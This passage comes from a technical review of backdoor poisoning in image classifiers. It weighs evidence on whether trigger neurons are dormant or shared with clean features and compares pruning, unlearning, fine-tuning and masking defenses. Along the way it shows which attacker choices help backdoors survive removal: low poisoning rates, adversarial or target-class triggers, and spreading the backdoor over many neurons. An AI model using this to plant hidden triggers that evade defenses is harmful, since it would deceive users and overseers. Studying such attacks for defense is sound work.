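where f is the network's output, θ_b is the set of weights at the end of the first stage, and ∇f is the gradient. Let θ_c be the weights after the second stage and x a triggered input. If the gradient is perpendicular to the overall change θ_c − θ_b, the last term is zero and the network's response to the trigger stays the same. Learning the clean task then leaves the backdoor intact.

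Real gradients are only roughly perpendicular, so Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the backdoor error after the second stage. The limit is twice the backdoor error after the first stage, plus twice the average squared change that clean training causes in the output for triggered inputs. This change is small when the gradients for clean and triggered inputs are nearly perpendicular.

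For the patch trigger, the angle was 72° after ten passes and 79° after 100. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for ten passes and then on clean data alone for 100. The angle at the end was 73°, clean accuracy was 91%, and the attack still worked every time. Most of the 14 attacks they studied tended towards perpendicular gradients at both stages, and some did so only after training had converged. They count an angle of about 70° as close enough to perpendicular, following earlier work on deep networks.

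Perpendicular gradients do not imply separate weights, let alone separate neurons, although Zhang and colleagues describe the backdoor as a compromised sub-network. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the clean output and (0, 1) for the triggered output. The gradients are perpendicular, and each output depends on its own weight. If the gradients are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are still perpendicular, but both outputs depend equally on both weights. Raising both weights by the same amount would then change the clean output and not the triggered one, but deleting either weight could damage both outputs.

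The reported angles also look less impressive when compared with chance. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in a space that size are almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of roughly 0.0003. An angle of 79° has a cosine of 0.19. If Zhang and colleagues took the angle over all the weights, the clean and backdoor gradients were much more closely aligned than unrelated directions. They must also have shared some weights, because gradients that involve entirely different weights are always perpendicular.

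This measure comes closest to causal contribution because a gradient gives the effect of a small change in each weight. But the premise is about deleting whole neurons, which is a much larger change, and gradients are weak evidence of its effect. The results explain why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place, and they are consistent with the second claim but don't test it. Zhang and colleagues predict that pruning should work best on attacks whose gradients are closest to perpendicular, because the compromised neurons should be easier to separate from the rest.

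### Weight changes when a network unlearns clean data

Unlearning reverses training by changing the weights so that the loss rises. If a researcher makes a backdoored network unlearn clean data, the weights that serve the clean task should change most, and weights that serve only the backdoor should be identifiable because they change less.

Li and colleagues tried this with an added penalty on large weights. Shrinking a weight that the clean task needs raises the clean loss, as intended, and lowers the penalty. Shrinking a weight that only the backdoor uses lowers the penalty but does not change the clean loss, so Li and colleagues expect such weights to shrink more slowly. A weight that serves both behaviors should shrink along with the clean ones.

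They measured the correlation between the size of a filter's weights and its importance to the clean task, before and after unlearning. They did not compare individual weights with a separate run that unlearned the poisoned data. They argue that all the filters in a clean network shrink at about the same rate, so the correlation survives. In a backdoored network, filters that contain backdoor weights stay large while contributing little to clean performance, so the correlation weakens. They classified a network as backdoored if the correlation fell to a fifth of its original value or less. This rule was right 98% of the time on average across six attacks, and at least 92.5% of the time for each attack.

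The size of that fall suggests that the backdoor affects many filters. The correlation is based on ranks, and moving 30 filters in a ranking of about 4,000 would lower it by less than 0.1. Unless the original correlation was weak, unlearning must have changed the order of far more filters than Li and colleagues had to remove to disable the backdoor. This agrees with the example of a few prominent neurons and many minor ones. However, the method detects a change across the whole network, so it doesn't show that every filter that moved was related to the trigger.

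The result indirectly supports the second claim, because it implies that part of the backdoor sits in weights that the clean task doesn't need. It doesn't show how neurons activate on clean inputs. Li and colleagues did not report the attack success rate after unlearning and before pruning. That rate would have been informative because unlearning clean data should have weakened the backdoor too if it depended heavily on weights that clean inputs need.

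Reconstructive neuron pruning, an earlier defense that both papers tested, first makes the network unlearn clean data. It then restores clean accuracy by adjusting how strongly each filter counts, and removes the filters that aren't needed for this recovery. Li and colleagues note that unlearning may neutralize the clean part of some hybrid filters, making them behave like pure backdoor filters. Removing such a filter also removes its original contribution to the clean task.

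This might help explain why the method's effect on clean accuracy varies so much. Against a patch trigger, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points in Li and colleagues' tests and by 9.1 points in Xu and colleagues' tests. For a trigger on correctly labeled images, the losses were 1.5 and 11.6 points. The two groups used different poisoning rates and training settings, so hybrid filters are only one possible reason for the difference. But filters that seem unnecessary after unlearning can evidently be important in the original network.

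### Features near the output

The remaining measurements treat a layer's outputs as a whole. Besides the angle between gradients, Zhang and colleagues study what they call linearity, meaning that a single flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. They argue that this boundary forms while the network learns the backdoor and persists as it learns the clean task. They attribute this to the trigger producing large positive pre-activations, which ReLU passes on unchanged. Several of the attacks they studied behaved this way.

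A clear boundary is evidence about representation. Like separate clusters, it can appear whether the trigger has dedicated neurons or shares them with clean inputs, so it does not settle any of the three claims about individual neurons.

Xu and colleagues divided the layer more directly, using a mask that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each output of the layer just before the classification step. They sought a mask that would preserve correct answers on clean images when the outputs were multiplied by it, and make the answers as wrong as possible when the outputs were multiplied by one minus the mask. The second set of outputs should contain the backdoor's features, because those push images towards the wrong class. For three attacks, including the one that warps the image, the second set produced a much higher loss than the first. The difference was smaller for three others, two of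 which use triggers calculated to resemble features of the target class.

The search for the mask uses only clean images, and a neuron that outputs zero on all of them cannot affect the result, because multiplying its output by a mask value still gives zero. So if the high loss in the first three attacks comes from backdoor features, the neurons carrying those features must be at least somewhat active on clean images. That would count against the strictest version of the first claim, that trigger neurons are completely inactive without the trigger. The evidence is indirect, because the method never uses the trigger and the misleading features it finds could come from something other than the backdoor.

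The three attacks with prominent features were also much easier to remove. After four pruning defenses, their average success rates were between 0.8% and 7.4%, compared with 45% to 85% for the three attacks with weaker contrasts. A backdoor's features can therefore be active on clean images and still be easy to separate from the features the clean task needs.

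## Conditions under which overlap grows

Backdoors in ordinarily poisoned networks vary in how easily they can be removed without hurting the clean task. Several choices by the attacker might explain the difference, including how many training examples carry the trigger, whether those examples keep their correct labels, and how closely the trigger resembles the target class. Testing whether one of these increases overlap requires changing it while holding the others fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly, and most measure how well the backdoor survives a defense, which is only loosely related to how many neurons it shares with clean features.

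### Fewer poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several poisoning rates. For a blended-image trigger, they plotted the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. Triggered images formed a group clearly separate from clean images of the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the two groups were mixed at 1%. The trigger, architecture and dataset were the same, so the poisoning rate is the likely cause of the difference.

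One possible reason is the makeup of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At a 10% poisoning rate, about 5,000 poisoned images also carry the target label, so roughly half the images with that label contain the trigger. At 1%, only about one in eleven does. Training may produce separate features for a group as large as half a class, but fit a small minority by adapting existing features. Min and colleagues did not test this.

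The t-SNE plots can't show whether the trigger and the target class share neurons. The method turns each image's 512 outputs into a point on a plane. It converts the distances between images in the original 512-dimensional space into probabilities that two images are neighbors, then moves the points until their neighbors on the plane match as well as possible. Because t-SNE uses only the distances, two networks with quite different neurons can produce the same plot.

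Suppose a layer has two neurons. In the first network, two clean images produce the outputs (4, 0) and (6, 0), and adding the trigger changes these to (4, 2) and (6, 2). The second neuron responds only to the trigger. In the second network, the clean images produce (2.8, 2.8) and (4.2, 4.2), and the triggered versions produce (1.4, 4.2) and (2.8, 5.7). Both neurons respond to clean images and to the trigger. Apart from rounding, the distances among the four images are the same in both networks, so t-SNE would produce the same plot from the same starting positions. A defender could delete the trigger's neuron in the first network, but the second network has no neuron that responds only to the trigger.

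Reducing 512 dimensions to two also discards information, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space. Qi and colleagues found this with their own mixed backdoor, which a linear boundary could separate from clean images.

### Why clean training fails at low poisoning rates

Min and colleagues also tested how well further training on clean images removes backdoors. They divided the network into a feature extractor, every layer except the last, and a classifier, the last layer, which turns the extractor's outputs into class scores. Training only the classifier cut attack success to below 5% for every attack they tried at poisoning rates of 10% and above, but it had no effect at low rates. The table gives averages over four attacks, each at 1% and 0.5% poisoning.

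| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Train the classifier only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Reset the classifier to random weights, then train the whole network | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Reset the classifier and freeze it, then train the feature extractor | 91.8% | 15.1% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2018 argument that sharing neurons exposes a backdoor to fine-tuning. If mixed features mean shared neurons, clean data would have produced gradients on the weights that carry the backdoors at 1%. Those backdoors should then have been easier to remove than the ones at 10%, but they were harder to remove.

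The three-neuron toy network shows how a shared neuron can receive gradients and still carry a backdoor. Suppose again that the trigger moves A and C inputs to the position of clean T inputs, so that the backdoor works entirely through g. The network already assigns T a probability of 99.7% on clean T inputs, so the gradient they produce on the weight from g to the score for T is only about −0.01. Because this gradient is negative, training raises the weight. Clean A and C inputs leave g at 0 and produce no gradient on this weight. Fine-tuning would therefore change the shared weight very little, and any change would strengthen the link between the trigger and T.

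Training only the classifier has a more basic limit, because the classifier receives only the extractor's outputs. If a triggered image and a clean image of the target class produce nearly the same outputs, a classifier that labels the clean image correctly will almost always give the triggered one the same label, however much clean data the defender uses.

The results at a 10% poisoning rate don't fit the 2018 argument well either. A neuron that is inactive on every clean image gets no gradient on its outgoing weights, so training the classifier should have left a dormant backdoor in place. Perhaps the trigger neurons were somewhat active on clean images, or perhaps they were inactive and training raised the weights of ordinary features until these outweighed the trigger. But a high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, since the blended backdoor that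 survived it in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also had a poisoning rate of 10%.

### The cost of pruning at different poisoning rates

Min and colleagues ran a defense called adversarial neuron pruning for comparison. It removes neurons that are sensitive to harmful noise in their weights, so it tests more directly than plots of distances whether backdoors share more neurons with clean features as the poisoning rate falls. If the backdoor and the clean task depend on the same neurons, removing the backdoor should reduce clean accuracy more than if they depend on separate ones.

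The next table shows by how many points pruning reduced clean accuracy and, after the slash, the attack success that remained. The traffic signs are from GTSRB, a collection of German signs in 43 classes.

| Data | Trigger | 5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 0.5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch | 2.5 / 0.5% | 2.1 / 0.8% | 10.0 / 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended image | 3.2 / 5.3% | 4.8 / 1.2% | 3.5 / 7.9% |
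| Traffic signs | Fixed patch | 0.1 / 0% | 0.0 / 0% | 0.0 / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Blended image | 1.6 / 0% | 5.5 / 41.0% | 7.5 / 45.1% |

The blended trigger on traffic signs fits the hypothesis. At 5% poisoning, the defender could prune away the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, while at lower rates pruning reduced clean accuracy more and removed less of the backdoor. But for the patch trigger on the same signs, pruning removed the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy at any poisoning rate. A low poisoning rate is therefore not enough to make a backdoor depend on neurons that the clean task needs.

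On CIFAR-10 the pattern is less regular. Averaged over all six attacks that Min and colleagues tested at each of these rates, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points at 5%, 3.8 at 1% and 4.3 at 0.5%. This modest trend is in the expected direction, but it rests on one reported result per setting. Min and colleagues also tuned the pruning threshold for each network to get low attack success while keeping clean accuracy high, so some of the differences may come from the choice of threshold.

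The network with the blended trigger at 1% is the one that produced the mixed t-SNE plot. Pruning reduced its attack success from 98.1% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. The backdoor was therefore at least partly separable from the clean task, but the loss in accuracy suggests that some of the removed neurons served both.

By contrast, the patch at 1% on CIFAR-10 still worked every time after the classifier was trained on clean data, but pruning nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. A backdoor can evidently survive training on clean data while sitting mostly in neurons that the clean task doesn't need. In such a case, the 2018 explanation that clean data don't reach the backdoor's neurons may still be right.

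### Feature shift tuning

Resetting the classifier to random weights and freezing it worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning because it forces the extractor to map each class's clean images to a new direction. The training data contains no triggered images, so they don't have to move with the target class. Afterward, images with the blended trigger formed a separate group on the t-SNE plot.

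The price was almost 3 points of clean accuracy, so Min and colleagues designed a milder version, called feature shift tuning. It resets the classifier, then trains the whole network to minimize

clean loss + α · ⟨w, w_old⟩, with the length of w held equal to the length of w_old

where w is the classifier's new weights and w_old its original ones. The term in angle brackets is the inner product, which multiplies each new weight by its old counterpart and adds up the results. It is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, so minimizing it pushes the new classifier away from the old one, and the extractor has to follow. The fixed length prevents the network from lowering this term simply by making the weights huge.

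Feature shift tuning reduced average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. One of the 19 used the attack by Qi and colleagues that deliberately mixes triggered and clean images, and its success rate fell from 83.0% to 1.4%.

Retraining separated triggered images from clean ones so easily that the two probably still produced different outputs in earlier layers, even when the last layer did not separate them. If two images produced identical outputs at some layer, no change to later layers could separate them. Dedicated trigger neurons could exist in those earlier layers, but the method adjusts every layer at once, so it doesn't identify them.

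Xu and colleagues later tested feature shift tuning on their own backdoored networks. It removed the warping backdoor completely, but the blended one still worked 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, where Min and colleagues had reported a success rate of 3.1%. The two groups trained their networks for different lengths of time and gave the defense different amounts of clean data. Min and colleagues had found that the method worked with as few as 50 clean images, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. The poisoning rate clearly isn't the only condition that determines how tightly a trigger attaches to the target class.

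### Correctly labeled poison

An attacker can also add the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class and leave their labels unchanged. *Temporal Poisoning* did this with spiking networks, using recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness at each pixel as a separate event. The trigger changes the timing of the events, for instance by squeezing a whole recording into one short burst, but not the number of events at each pixel. Pruning failed to remove the backdoor, and the paper attributes this to the correct labels, which it says force the network to use the same neurons for the trigger and clean features.

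The researchers tested two architectures on each of three datasets, pruning the least active neurons in the last spiking layer before the readout until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 points. Attack success was unchanged in three of the six cases. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three training runs. These drops vary so much between runs that they may not reflect a reliable effect.

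*Temporal Poisoning* inferred sharing from these results without measuring it neuron by neuron. It argues that correctly labeled poison never modifies the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. But mislabeled poison also changes the weights only through training, and training can bring inactive neurons into use.

In these networks that is fairly easy. A spike is all or nothing, so its true derivative is no use for training, and the researchers replace it with a smooth curve:

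gradient factor = 1 / (1 + π²(H − 1)²)

H is the neuron's internal potential, and the neuron fires at H = 1. The factor is 1 at this threshold and about 0.09 at H = 0, so a neuron that never fires can receive gradients on its incoming weights, unlike a silent ReLU neuron, and may become a dedicated trigger neuron.

Two conditions besides correct labels could also have caused the sharing. The networks were trained on clean data alone for 5 to 54 passes before the poisoned data was introduced. By then they had features for every class, which may have made them more likely to reuse those features for the trigger. The trigger also affects the whole recording, so it probably disturbs many neurons. Testing the role of the labels would have required pruning a second set of networks, trained with the same trigger and schedule but with wrong labels on the poisoned data.

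Another result in the same paper shows that pruning can fail without any mixing of representations. In the convolutional network trained on digits, a detector using firing rates in the pruned layer found every poisoned sample and flagged only 1% of clean ones, for both triggers that worked well on that network. Triggered and clean samples were clearly separate in that layer, but pruning its least active neurons did not weaken the backdoor at all.

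Xu and colleagues came closer to varying only the labels in an experiment on CIFAR-10. For the trigger, they shrank a photograph of an automobile to 8 by 8 pixels and pasted it onto 5% of the training images. They tested it with correct and with changed labels, and with automobile or airplane as the target class. The table shows attack success before any defense, after pruning by Lipschitz bound, and after fine-tuning with FT-SAM.

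| Labels on the poisoned images | Target class | No defense | Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Automobile | 74.6% | 70.7% | 9.4% |
| Correct | Airplane | 94.4% | 93.5% | 31.4% |
| Changed to the target | Automobile | 100% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Changed to the target | Airplane | 100% | 100% | 7.4% |

Pruning hardly affected backdoors with either correct or changed labels. A backdoor that shares more neurons with clean features should survive pruning better, so this comparison does not support the idea that correct labels increase sharing. After FT-SAM, correct labels helped the backdoor considerably when the target was airplane, but not at all when it was automobile. These networks appear to have been trained with the step from Grond that spreads a backdoor over many neurons, which could easily hide any smaller effect of the labels.

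### Competition between the trigger and ordinary features

Correct labels did clearly weaken the attack before any defense was applied. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation, based on attackers who can poison only part of the training data. With the same trigger and 1,000 poisoned images, the attack worked best when the images came from all classes and had changed labels. It worked less well when they all came from one class other than the target, and worst when they came from the target class and kept their labels.

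In the last case, ordinary features compete with the trigger. The network can easily classify a patched fish labeled as a fish without using the patch, because thousands of clean images have already linked fish features to that label. The training update to the trigger's weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already assigns to the label. If fish features alone bring p to 99%, the update is a hundredth of what it would be if p were 0.

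Li, Sun and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that the network uses both the trigger and ordinary features when it decides on a poisoned image. This is a fourth sense of overlap, concerning decisions, in addition to shared activation, shared causal contribution and mixed representations. Part of their evidence comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influence the network's decision. The highlighted regions differed substantially between images with the same patch, which suggests that the rest of the image also mattered. But Grad-CAM maps don't show whether different regions influence the decision through the same neurons.

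They also compared a small patch with a blended image and found that the blended trigger lost more effectiveness when the attacker had limited data. They attribute this to the blended trigger's closer resemblance to natural images. But the two triggers also differ in size, visibility and position, so the comparison can't separate the effect of resemblance from that of trigger strength.

In a better test, the researchers kept the trigger and weakened the features competing with it. Before adding the trigger, they added faint noise to each image to be poisoned. They calculated the noise using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to make CLIP's similarity scores for the image equal across all class names. With correctly labeled poisoned images from CIFAR-100 and a VGG-16 convolutional network, this raised attack success by a relative 187% for the patch, 150% for the blended image, and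 110% and 229% for two triggers designed with CLIP.

Of all these experiments, this one isolates competition best, because each comparison used the same trigger with and without the noise. It is good evidence that ordinary features in the poisoned images hinder learning of the trigger, but it doesn't show whether they also cause the network to encode the trigger in the same neurons. Competition might produce a backdoor that relies on class features, or just a weak backdoor in separate neurons. A researcher could test this by measuring the changes in clean and backdoor loss for each filter in networks trained with and without the noise.

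### Triggers made from target-class features

A trigger that contains features of the target class could activate the neurons that already recognize that class. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing three kinds of faint trigger in Grond, all with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Trigger | No defense | Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
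| Adversarial pattern calculated for each image | 69.3% | 46.6% | 24.6% |
| One adversarial pattern for all images | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

Both adversarial patterns push the network towards the target class. Grond usually uses the pattern shared by all images as its trigger, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this pattern works best because it exploits features of the target class.

The random noise never produced a backdoor, so its low success rates after the defenses are not evidence about overlap. The competition described above may well be why, since the poisoned images kept their labels and could be classified by their own class features. Both adversarial triggers produced backdoors, but one was much stronger. The weaker one kept 67% of its original success rate after pruning and 35% after FT-SAM, while the stronger one kept 90% and 82%. A weak backdoor may simply be easier to reduce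 until it no longer changes the prediction. The two triggers also differ in whether every image carries the same pattern, and a shared pattern is easier to learn whatever features it contains.

The comparison using an automobile photograph avoids most of these problems because Xu and colleagues kept the trigger the same and changed only the target class. With changed labels, the backdoor worked 100% of the time for both targets, so this measure showed no difference in trigger strength. Pruning had no effect on either backdoor. After FT-SAM, attack success was 12.2% when the photograph matched the target class and 7.4% when it did not, a small difference based on one photograph and one pair of classes. With correct labels, the attack did worse with the matching target, probably because the trigger competed with the automobile already in the picture and added little that the network needed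 to learn. Resemblance to the target class therefore had no consistent effect in the comparison that best isolates it. A shrunken photograph may be a poor test, though, if the network responds to it as a patch rather than as an automobile.

A different test in the same paper suggests that adversarial triggers do depend on clean features. Xu and colleagues ran a defense called CT, which trains a network on the poisoned data together with batches of clean, randomly labeled images. The random labels disrupt the links between ordinary features and classes, but they should leave the link between a trigger and its target intact because those batches contain no triggers. The defender then flags every training image to which the network still assigns its dataset label. If the trigger works through ordinary features, the random labels should disrupt the backdoor too, and the defense should miss the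 poisoned images.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the defense caught all 500 images with the *BadNets* patch and wrongly flagged 73 of 49,500 clean ones. For Grond, it caught 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690 clean images. This fits the idea that Grond's trigger relies on features of the clean task, but the gap could also come from differences in the attacks' trigger visibility and labels, or from Grond spreading its backdoor over many neurons.

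Varying the poisoning rate within Grond removes those differences. At 5%, the defense caught 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images, but at 2.5% it caught only 115 of 1,250. With the *BadNets* patch, the defense still caught every patched image at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. A lower poisoning rate seems to matter mainly for some triggers, as with the blended and patch triggers on traffic signs. Grond's attack success also fell, from 99.4% at the 5% rate to 95.8% at 2.5%, but that decline is probably too small to explain the change in detection.

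## What the results of pruning defenses show

Researchers have run pruning defenses on many more backdoored networks than they have examined neuron by neuron, but the results are only indirect evidence about the dormant-neuron premise. When a defense fails, the network may be using the trigger neurons for clean inputs, but the defense may also have pruned the wrong layer or stopped too early. When a defense succeeds, something other than the pruning may have removed the backdoor. In the most useful tests, researchers run several defenses on the same networks, and each defense chooses neurons differently.

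### Quiet neurons and sensitive neurons

Xu and colleagues ran such a test on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows attack success for five of their 12 backdoors, all of which worked at least 97% of the time before any defense. Fine-pruning removes neurons that activate little on clean inputs, and the next three defenses use other criteria. The last column shows fine-tuning without pruning.

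| Trigger | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Lipschitz pruning | Pruning after unlearning and recovery | Fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Pattern blended into the image (Blend) | 99.99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Target-class features on correctly labeled images (Narcissus) | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
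| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Trigger that varies with the image (IAD) | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The blended trigger gives the clearest contrast. Adversarial neuron pruning nearly eliminated this backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points, while fine-pruning lowered it by 1.3 points and left the backdoor intact. The backdoor therefore depended on neurons that the network could lose with little effect on clean accuracy, but these were apparently not the neurons least active on clean inputs. This is stronger evidence against the claim that trigger neurons are inactive on clean inputs than against the claim that they are separable. A shortage of clean data doesn't explain why fine-pruning failed, because Xu and colleagues gave it 5% of the training set and gave adversarial neuron pruning only 1%.

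Other backdoors in the same experiment fit this reading. Lipschitz pruning cut attack success to below 7% for four of the six backdoors whose success rate had stayed above 90% after fine-pruning. It also lowered clean accuracy in those four networks by 2.8 to 4.8 points, so some of the channels it removed probably mattered to the clean task.

Narcissus is a better candidate for real overlap between the trigger and clean features. Adversarial neuron pruning lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, and the attack still worked about half the time. Fine-tuning with FT-SAM cut attack success to 24.0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. The difference in lost clean accuracy was larger for the mixed backdoor by Qi and colleagues. Pruning after unlearning and recovery reduced its success to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 14.1 points, while feature shift tuning reduced its success to 1.2%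 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Perhaps these backdoors share whole neurons with clean features but use them differently, so that slightly adjusting many weights can remove the backdoor with less damage to clean features than deleting neurons. The pruning methods may also have chosen the wrong neurons.

Fine-pruning removed both backdoors in the last two rows, but so did fine-tuning alone, so these results provide little evidence for the dormant-neuron premise. For nine of the 12 backdoors, fine-tuning alone left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 2.0 points on average, compared with 0.9 for fine-pruning, which suggests that it changed the networks more.

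One result does favor the premise. In the DFBA attack, the attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights as a path with one neuron in each layer except the output layer. Fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.03%, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 10.1%. Both lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Removing quiet neurons can evidently help when the attacker has given the backdoor its own neurons.

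### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

The later defenses replace clean activation with other signs that a neuron serves a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb the network's weights instead of its inputs. With their changes, a ReLU neuron outputs

max(0, (1 + δ) · w · x + (1 + ξ) · b)

where δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε, chosen separately for each neuron to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. For the same limit ε, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one. Most of those mistakes were the attacker's label, although none of the images carried the trigger.

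The defense then looks for a mask, which multiplies each neuron's weights by a number m between 0 and 1. The mask has to keep the following quantity low:

α · (clean loss with the mask) + (1 − α) · (clean loss with the mask and the most harmful δ and ξ)

The constant α sets the balance between clean accuracy and resistance to the disturbance. Finally, the defender removes neurons whose m is below a threshold. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, so a small clean dataset is enough to fit the mask.

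Wu and Wang explain their observation with the old premise, assuming that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images and that the disturbance activates it. But the method doesn't require dormant neurons, and it may work poorly on very dormant ones. Suppose a neuron has w · x = 1 and b = −3, so its sum is −2 and its output is zero. If ε is 0.4, the disturbance can raise the sum to at most 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, so the neuron stays off unless its inputs also change.

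Amplifying a neuron that clean inputs already activate can be enough to trigger a backdoor. In the three-neuron toy network, clean C inputs set h to 2, and the network switches to the attacker's class T once h exceeds 4. If each of four layers amplifies the signal by 20%, h rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, to 4.15, and the network labels a clean C input as T. The success of adversarial neuron pruning is therefore no evidence that the neurons it removes are dormant, even though its inventors expected them to be.

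### Large weights, unlearning and reconstructed triggers

Lipschitz pruning needs no data at all. Zheng and colleagues remove every channel whose Lipschitz bound exceeds

layer mean + u · layer standard deviation

where u is the only setting the defender has to choose. Clean activation plays no part in this decision. When the method works, it supports the claim that a few unusually sensitive channels carry the backdoor, whether or not clean inputs activate them.

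In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) make a backdoored network unlearn clean images until its accuracy is near chance. To restore the clean task, they train only one multiplier per filter, because retraining individual weights could return the network to its original state. They then prune the filters whose multipliers fall towards zero. In one network with a patch trigger, removing 41 neurons cut attack success from 100% to 0.20%.

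They describe the backdoor less strictly than the original premise does, allowing that clean and backdoor neurons may overlap, although they still call the backdoor neurons dormant when they explain the recovery step. They report that the unlearned network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label. Once unlearning has suppressed the clean features, ordinary images can apparently produce the backdoor's output. The backdoor neurons may already have been slightly active on those images, or unlearning may have changed earlier layers enough to activate them.

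A more recent approach tries to estimate what the trigger does. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by a group at the Japanese company NTT, starts from the outputs of the layer just before the class scores. For each class k, the method finds the shortest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

minimize ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x_i + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j

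Here x_i is the layer's output for image i, and w_k and w_j are the weights that produce the scores for classes k and j. The group expects the attacker's class to need an unusually short shift, because the backdoor brings that class closer to all the others. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the shift for the attacker's class correlated strongly with the real trigger-activated changes.

However, the trigger may not produce the shortest shift. In the toy network, after accounting for the constants in the class scores, the shortest shift into T raises h by 0.79 and g by 1.32. The real trigger raises h by 5.33 on average and does not change g. A defender who pruned according to the shortest shift would remove g first, which would end the recognition of class T and leave the attack working. The NTT group found that fine-tuning against the estimated shift removed backdoors more effectively than pruning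 with it. This makes sense if the trigger's effect is a direction spread across several neurons, but it could also be because fine-tuning can correct mistakes that pruning cannot.

### Masks with a shared backbone

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, build sharing into the defense. They train two opposing masks, one meant to remove the backdoor and keep the clean task, the other to do the reverse. For each channel,

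mask = S(k(a − 0.5)) + s · S(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = S(k(0.5 − a)) + s · S(k(a − 0.5))

S is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a large k makes it behave almost like a switch. The number a determines which mask keeps the channel. When a is near 1, the ordinary mask keeps it and the inverse mask multiplies it by s. When a is near 0, the inverse mask keeps it and the ordinary mask multiplies it by s. If s is near 1, both masks keep the channel, so it is part of a shared backbone that neither can prune.

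To find the backdoor without knowing the trigger, the method alters clean images until the full network and the network under the inverse mask give the same wrong answer. Since the inverse mask has removed parts that only the clean task needs, the altered images must cause this error through the shared backbone or the backdoor's own channels. Training then adjusts the ordinary mask until the altered images get their correct labels again.

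Dunnett and colleagues give a practical reason for the backbone of shared channels. Without it, the two masks would have to split the network into two working networks, each with some channels in every layer. Their argument is about how to build the masks, but it also raises a problem for treating a backdoor as a separate sub-network. The clean and backdoor behaviors start from the same image and end at the same class scores, and they may well share much of the computation in between.

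### Capping activations

UNIT, an activation-capping defense, keeps every neuron. It uses a small set of clean inputs to estimate a tight upper limit on each neuron's normal activation, then caps activations at that limit when the network runs.

Capping can work on shared neurons, such as h in the toy network, and also on dormant ones, whose limit is near zero, so its success doesn't show which kind the backdoor uses. Comparing deletion and capping on the same neurons would be more informative. If deletion lowered clean accuracy and capping did not, the network would have to be using those neurons on clean inputs, with activations in their normal range.

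Capping instead assumes that triggers drive important neurons far above their clean range, as they did in UNIT's networks. It can therefore miss triggers that suppress neurons or shift many of them slightly. Attacks that train triggered inputs to resemble clean ones make both low and high neuron activation less useful as signs of a backdoor.

### Different studies, different winners

The contrast between quiet and sensitive neurons appears inconsistently, so it isn't strong evidence. The table compares attack success after fine-pruning and after adversarial neuron pruning in three studies that used ResNet18 and CIFAR-10.

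| Study | Patch: fine-pruning | Patch: adversarial neuron pruning | Blended: fine-pruning | Blended: adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 5.3% | 0.5% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 71.7% | 1.1% | 99.99% | 0.3% |
| NTT group | 100% | 2.7% | 14.0% | 91.1% |

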